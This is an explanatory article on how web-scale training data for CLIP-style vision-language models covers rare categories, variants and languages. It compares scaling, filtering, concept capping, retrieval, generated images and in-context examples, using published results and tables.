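A model trained on a web corpus might also do well on unusual tests because the corpus contains pictures much like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training corpus, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in it.

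The team then removed 8.3 million of the 201 million training images, every one that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score would be expected to reach about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained.

But the purge removed only drawings that resembled the test images, such as similar sketches of dogs, and left many others from which a model could learn what drawings look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the purged corpus still consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a corpus of 57 million images that was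 almost free of renditions. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on this corpus and on two others of the same size, measured on test sets that the team had cleaned in the same way.

| Training corpus | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
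| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The proportional loss was about the same for corpora of 4 million and 57 million images, so the team expects it to persist in larger ones. That is plausible, but corpora now contain billions of images, far more than the team tested.

CLIP remained robust on photographs under both challenges. On a group of tests that included ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on all the images. Training on varied photographs evidently helps a model with new photographs, but much less with drawings.

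A photograph of a mug in a kitchen sink differs less from a catalogue photograph than a drawing does, so these results are fairly encouraging for the mug example. But the corpus of photographs presumably contained both catalogue and field photographs. Neither study ran the direct test, which would be to remove all the field photographs from a web corpus and retrain.

### From 10 billion pairs to 100 billion

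The largest published test of scale is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. The team collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering for quality or language, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each corpus. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the 10-billion corpus saw each pair about ten times. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of new pairs over repeated ones. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

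| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet pictures | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the right English caption (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Guessing the country of Dollar Street pictures | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Finding the right Telugu caption | 96.4% | 73.1% | 65.3% |

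The last tenfold increase in training data made no statistically significant difference overall on standard tests such as ImageNet and COCO. It improved the models much more at guessing the country where a photo was taken, raising the middle-sized model's accuracy on Dollar Street from 35.9% to 41.7%. The models hardly improved at naming the objects in the same collection. The largest model's error fell by 1.2 points and the smallest model's by 0.3, while the middle-sized model's rose from 48.1% to 49.0%.

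The team also fitted curves to estimate how low each error rate could go with unlimited training. For the largest model, the estimated limit for guessing countries fell from 56.4% to 52.5% with the bigger corpus. For naming objects it stayed at about 44%.

In the country-guessing test, the model gets ten labelled pictures from each country, so its embeddings only have to differ between places. Wall paint, plants or a sign in the background may be enough. But to name a clay hearth as a stove, the model must have learned to link that kind of object with the word. From the larger corpus, the models apparently learned more about how homes look in different countries, but not much more about what people there call the things inside. Captions could explain this, since people often mention where a picture was taken but seldom mention the stove.

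Dollar Street's disputed labels, such as "refrigerator" for a clay pot, are another possible explanation, because more data won't lead a model to predict them. Either way, if a model gets better at guessing countries, a developer shouldn't treat that as evidence of better coverage within a category.

The Dollar Street results give little support to the team's claim that scale reduced the differences between groups. When the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, the largest model's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.1% for the poorest homes and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for the richest. The gap narrowed by about one point, mostly because the model got worse on the richest homes. For the middle-sized model, the gap grew slightly.

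Scale helps most with languages like Telugu, which accounts for 0.036% of the web pages, or very roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest corpus and 36 million in the largest. Maori accounts for 0.001%, or very roughly a million pairs in the largest corpus, and the error was still 99% with that corpus. A million pairs would be plenty for one category, but these have to cover a whole vocabulary.

A larger model does not make up for missing data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the parts of a street scene that CLIP selected for words in other languages with the parts it selected for the same words in English. The gap in overlap between well-covered and poorly covered languages was 0.114 for the smaller model and 0.143 for the larger, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. Only three of the languages were poorly covered, so the increase may not hold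 more generally.

The benefits of scale also largely disappeared when the team used the middle-sized encoders in PaliGemma, a multimodal language model. After further training on a range of tasks, it averaged 75.1 with the encoder trained on the 1-billion corpus and 75.3 with the one trained on the 100-billion corpus. Few of those tasks would reveal better coverage of unusual homes.

### What quality filters discard

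Most developers filter a crawl before training on it. The Google DeepMind team compared three corpora of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of English pairs, the second contained English pairs that CLIP scored as good matches, and the third contained pairs chosen by a model the team had trained to judge whether a text fits its picture. The table gives the error rates of the middle-sized models trained on these corpora.

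| Test | Unfiltered English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet pictures | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 37.0% | 34.0% | 36.2% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Guessing the country of Dollar Street pictures | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Naming landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |

CLIP's filter slightly improved results on the standard tests but worsened them on every test related to geography. A developer who checked only ImageNet and COCO would have considered it an improvement. The filter raised the error more on objects from the richest homes (from 34.3% to 37.8%) than on objects from the poorest (from 67.0% to 67.9%).

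The other filter's results are harder to interpret because it was the worst by far for countries and landmarks but the best for household objects. The household result contradicts the team's general conclusion that filtered corpora do worse on culturally diverse tests. One possible reason is that the filter rejected captions that name places and kept those that describe what the picture shows, so a model trained on the remaining data would learn more about objects and less about places.

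These appear to be single training runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the losses of 10 to 26 points on countries and landmarks are too large to be chance.

Filtering also reduces the amount of training data. When Fang and colleagues dropped the captions that a filter did not recognise as English, their corpus of ImageNet photographs shrank by a fifth. The remaining captions were cleaner, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. Losing a fifth of the data matters far more in a corpus this small than in a web crawl of billions of images.

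### Repeating rare examples

Developers can also change the proportions of a corpus without adding anything to it. The Google DeepMind team raised each of seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, to 1% of the training examples and drew the other 93% from the original mix.

With the 100-billion corpus, the middle-sized model's average error at matching pictures and captions in these languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%. For the common languages it rose from 45.4% to 45.8%, and on ImageNet from 28.5% to 28.8%. Swahili gained most in finding the right caption for a picture, where the error fell from 79.5% to 65.8%.

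This exchange is good but limited, because raising Maori from 0.001% to 1% of the training data means showing the model the same million or so pairs about a thousand times each. The error rate for finding the right picture for a Maori caption fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. Repetition did not help the model name household objects in Dollar Street, where the error rate went from 49.0% to 49.2%.

### Capping common concepts

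MetaCLIP, which Meta researchers introduced in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), limits the common concepts instead. It reconstructs the method that OpenAI had used for CLIP's private corpus, and works as follows:

1. Start with a long list of words and phrases, the concepts.
2. Keep only the pairs whose text contains at least one of them.
3. Count the pairs that match each concept.
4. Set a cap, such as 20,000. If a concept has fewer matches than this, keep them all. If it has more, give each match a chance of cap ÷ matches.
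5. If a text matches several concepts, draw once for each and keep the pair if any draw succeeds.

If "mug" matches 2 million texts and "wormsnake" matches 500 (both counts are invented), each mug text has a 1% chance of being kept for its mug match, and every wormsnake text is kept. Mugs were 4,000 times as common as wormsnakes before the cap and are still about 40 times as common after it. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024), a mathematical study, describes such resampling as a single step towards an even distribution of concepts.

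Capping improves accuracy on standard tests. A model trained on 400 million capped pairs reached 65.5% on ImageNet and averaged 58.2% over 26 tests, while a model trained on the whole pool of 1.6 billion matching pairs reached 61.9% and averaged 56.6%. The larger pool contained everything in the smaller one, so the extra pairs lowered accuracy, at least for a fixed amount of training, because they took up training time that would otherwise have gone to rarer concepts. The capped corpus also gave better results than CLIP's own corpus of the same size, with 70.8% against 68.3% on ImageNet for one size of model.

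The list of concepts also matters. A list built from the 500,000 most frequent terms in the web texts themselves worked less well.

*Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from English to the rest of the web. According to Meta FAIR's project page, no method had existed for balancing concepts in other languages, and earlier multilingual models tended to do worse than English-only ones. The new method gives each language its own list of concepts and its own cap, because a cap that suits English would remove almost nothing from a small language's data. Chuang and colleagues also raise the cap for larger corpora, from 20,000 for 400 million pairs to 170,000 for 2.5 billion.

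Capping reduces coverage within a category, and this loss does not show up in ImageNet scores. If 10% of the 2 million mug pictures show mugs in use, the cap reduces those pictures from 200,000 to about 2,000, and catalogue photographs still make up 90% of the mugs. A variant that had 2,000 pictures is left with about 20. As Tang and colleagues argued, balancing the categories does not change the imbalance within each one.

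The last step of the method reduces this effect slightly. If "sink" matches 200,000 texts, each has a 10% chance of being kept because of that match. A text that mentions both a mug and a sink then has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%, chance of being kept, about eleven times the 1% chance for a text that mentions only a mug. Capping therefore favours unusual variants that people describe, but it doesn't help with a greasy mug whose caption leaves out the grease.

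### Searching for the missing pictures

A developer who knows what is missing from the training data can look for it, for example by computing embeddings of a few field photographs and retrieving the closest images from a large collection. If one web image in 10 million shows the missing variant, LAION-5B contains about 585 images of it, enough to justify the search.

The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues offers indirect evidence that this could work. Removing the training images closest to a test set lowered accuracy on that test much more than removing the same number at random. A model trained on the 100 million LAION images closest to six ImageNet-related tests also roughly matched one trained on twice as many images. But all six tests concern common ImageNet categories, so the result doesn't show how much retrieval would help with a wormsnake.

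Searching by image can find mugs that no caption mentions, but someone still has to add the word "mug" before a contrastive model can learn from them. The results also tend to resemble the examples used for the search, as probably happened when DataComp selected images close to ImageNet's. Image search cannot find pictures that nobody has put online, which probably include most pictures of milling tools on packaging lines.

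### Generating the missing pictures

Image generators can supply pictures that the web lacks, but they were also trained on web images. Zeng and colleagues showed that generators reproduce the skew of their training images, and warned that training on generated images could amplify that skew. For example, a developer who asks for 10,000 pictures of clocks may get thousands set to 10:10.

More specific instructions help, as they did for clocks when the request included a drawing of the dials. For *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) needed pictures of invented animals that combined the shape of one thing with the texture and pattern of others. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Image one reference picture for the shape and another for the surface, then checked every result by hand. Of 1,600 images, 1,103 showed all three features correctly. Generators can therefore produce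 combinations that hardly exist in any corpus, but without that check, nearly a third of these pictures would have given a model false training examples.

Generated images work best for variations a developer can specify exactly, such as the same mug on 50 backgrounds. They help much less with variations nobody has thought of, which cause many of the failures after deployment.

### Teaching a concept at the time of use

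Multimodal language models can also learn from examples in the request, without further training. Ogata and colleagues tested how well they do this. Their benchmark is named after the philosopher W. V. Quine's puzzle about "gavagai", a foreign word whose meaning a single observation cannot settle. A model sees one picture of a new concept and a few without it, and must then classify further pictures.

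The negative examples do much to narrow down the concept. Suppose a user wants to teach "chipped mug" with a photograph of a chipped blue mug in a sink. The concept could be any non-empty combination of chipped, blue and in a sink, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities. A second photograph, labelled "no", shows an intact blue mug in a sink. This rules out "blue", "in a sink" and "blue and in a sink", because the second photograph has all of those features. The four remaining possibilities all include "chipped", but only "chipped" alone covers a chipped white mug on a table. To settle whether that mug counts, the user needs to give another example or say that only one feature matters.

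The defining feature in the benchmark's generated pictures was always a single shape, texture or pattern. The score averages the accuracy on pictures that show the concept and the accuracy on pictures that do not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Overall | Shape | Texture | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.904 | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.812 |
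| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.671 | 0.762 | 0.665 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.659 | 0.782 | 0.684 | 0.509 |
| CLIP, comparing embeddings only | 0.608 | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.541 |

The two commercial models did well, but every language model's instructions included the hint that exactly one shape, texture or pattern defined the concept. Ogata and colleagues report that even the best models benefited substantially from this hint. A user who could describe the relevant kind of feature in advance would have less need for examples. Many open models still failed when the researchers supplied a correct list of each picture's features, so their difficulty was partly in reasoning.

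The team also used photographs of 297 species that biologists had described since 2025, too recently for their names to be common in training data. Telling a new species from its close relatives remained difficult, and step-by-step instructions helped little. Examples can define a new category, but a model can't use them to learn a difference that its visual encoder doesn't detect.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

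A false cue is the hardest coverage problem to fix with web data, because new pictures from the same sources contain the same cue, as LAION's watermarked carton images did. Breaking the link between the cue and the object requires pictures of each without the other.

| Remedy | Rare category | Missing variant | False cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger crawl | Yes, with slowly diminishing gains | Only if the new pages show it | Rarely |
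| A quality filter | Can make it rarer | Can remove it | Only for marks it can detect |
| Repeating rare examples or capping common ones | Yes, if captions name it | Mostly not | No |
| Searching with example photographs | Yes, if it is online | Yes, if it is online | Yes, with examples that lack the cue |
| Generated images | Only if the generator can draw it | Yes, if someone can specify it | Yes, by changing the cue alone |
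| Examples at the time of use | Yes | Yes, if the model can see the difference | Yes, with well-chosen negatives |
| Labelled photographs from the place of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for cues that vary there |

Labelled photographs from the place of use can address the most gaps but cost the most to collect. Training on shelf photographs closed much of Walmart's gap, and training on evenly spread clock times largely stopped one model from answering "10:10". A developer with a large and varied corpus might need only a modest number of field photographs of sinks, if these work the way renditions did in a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The researchers added renditions to corpora of photographs, and models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.
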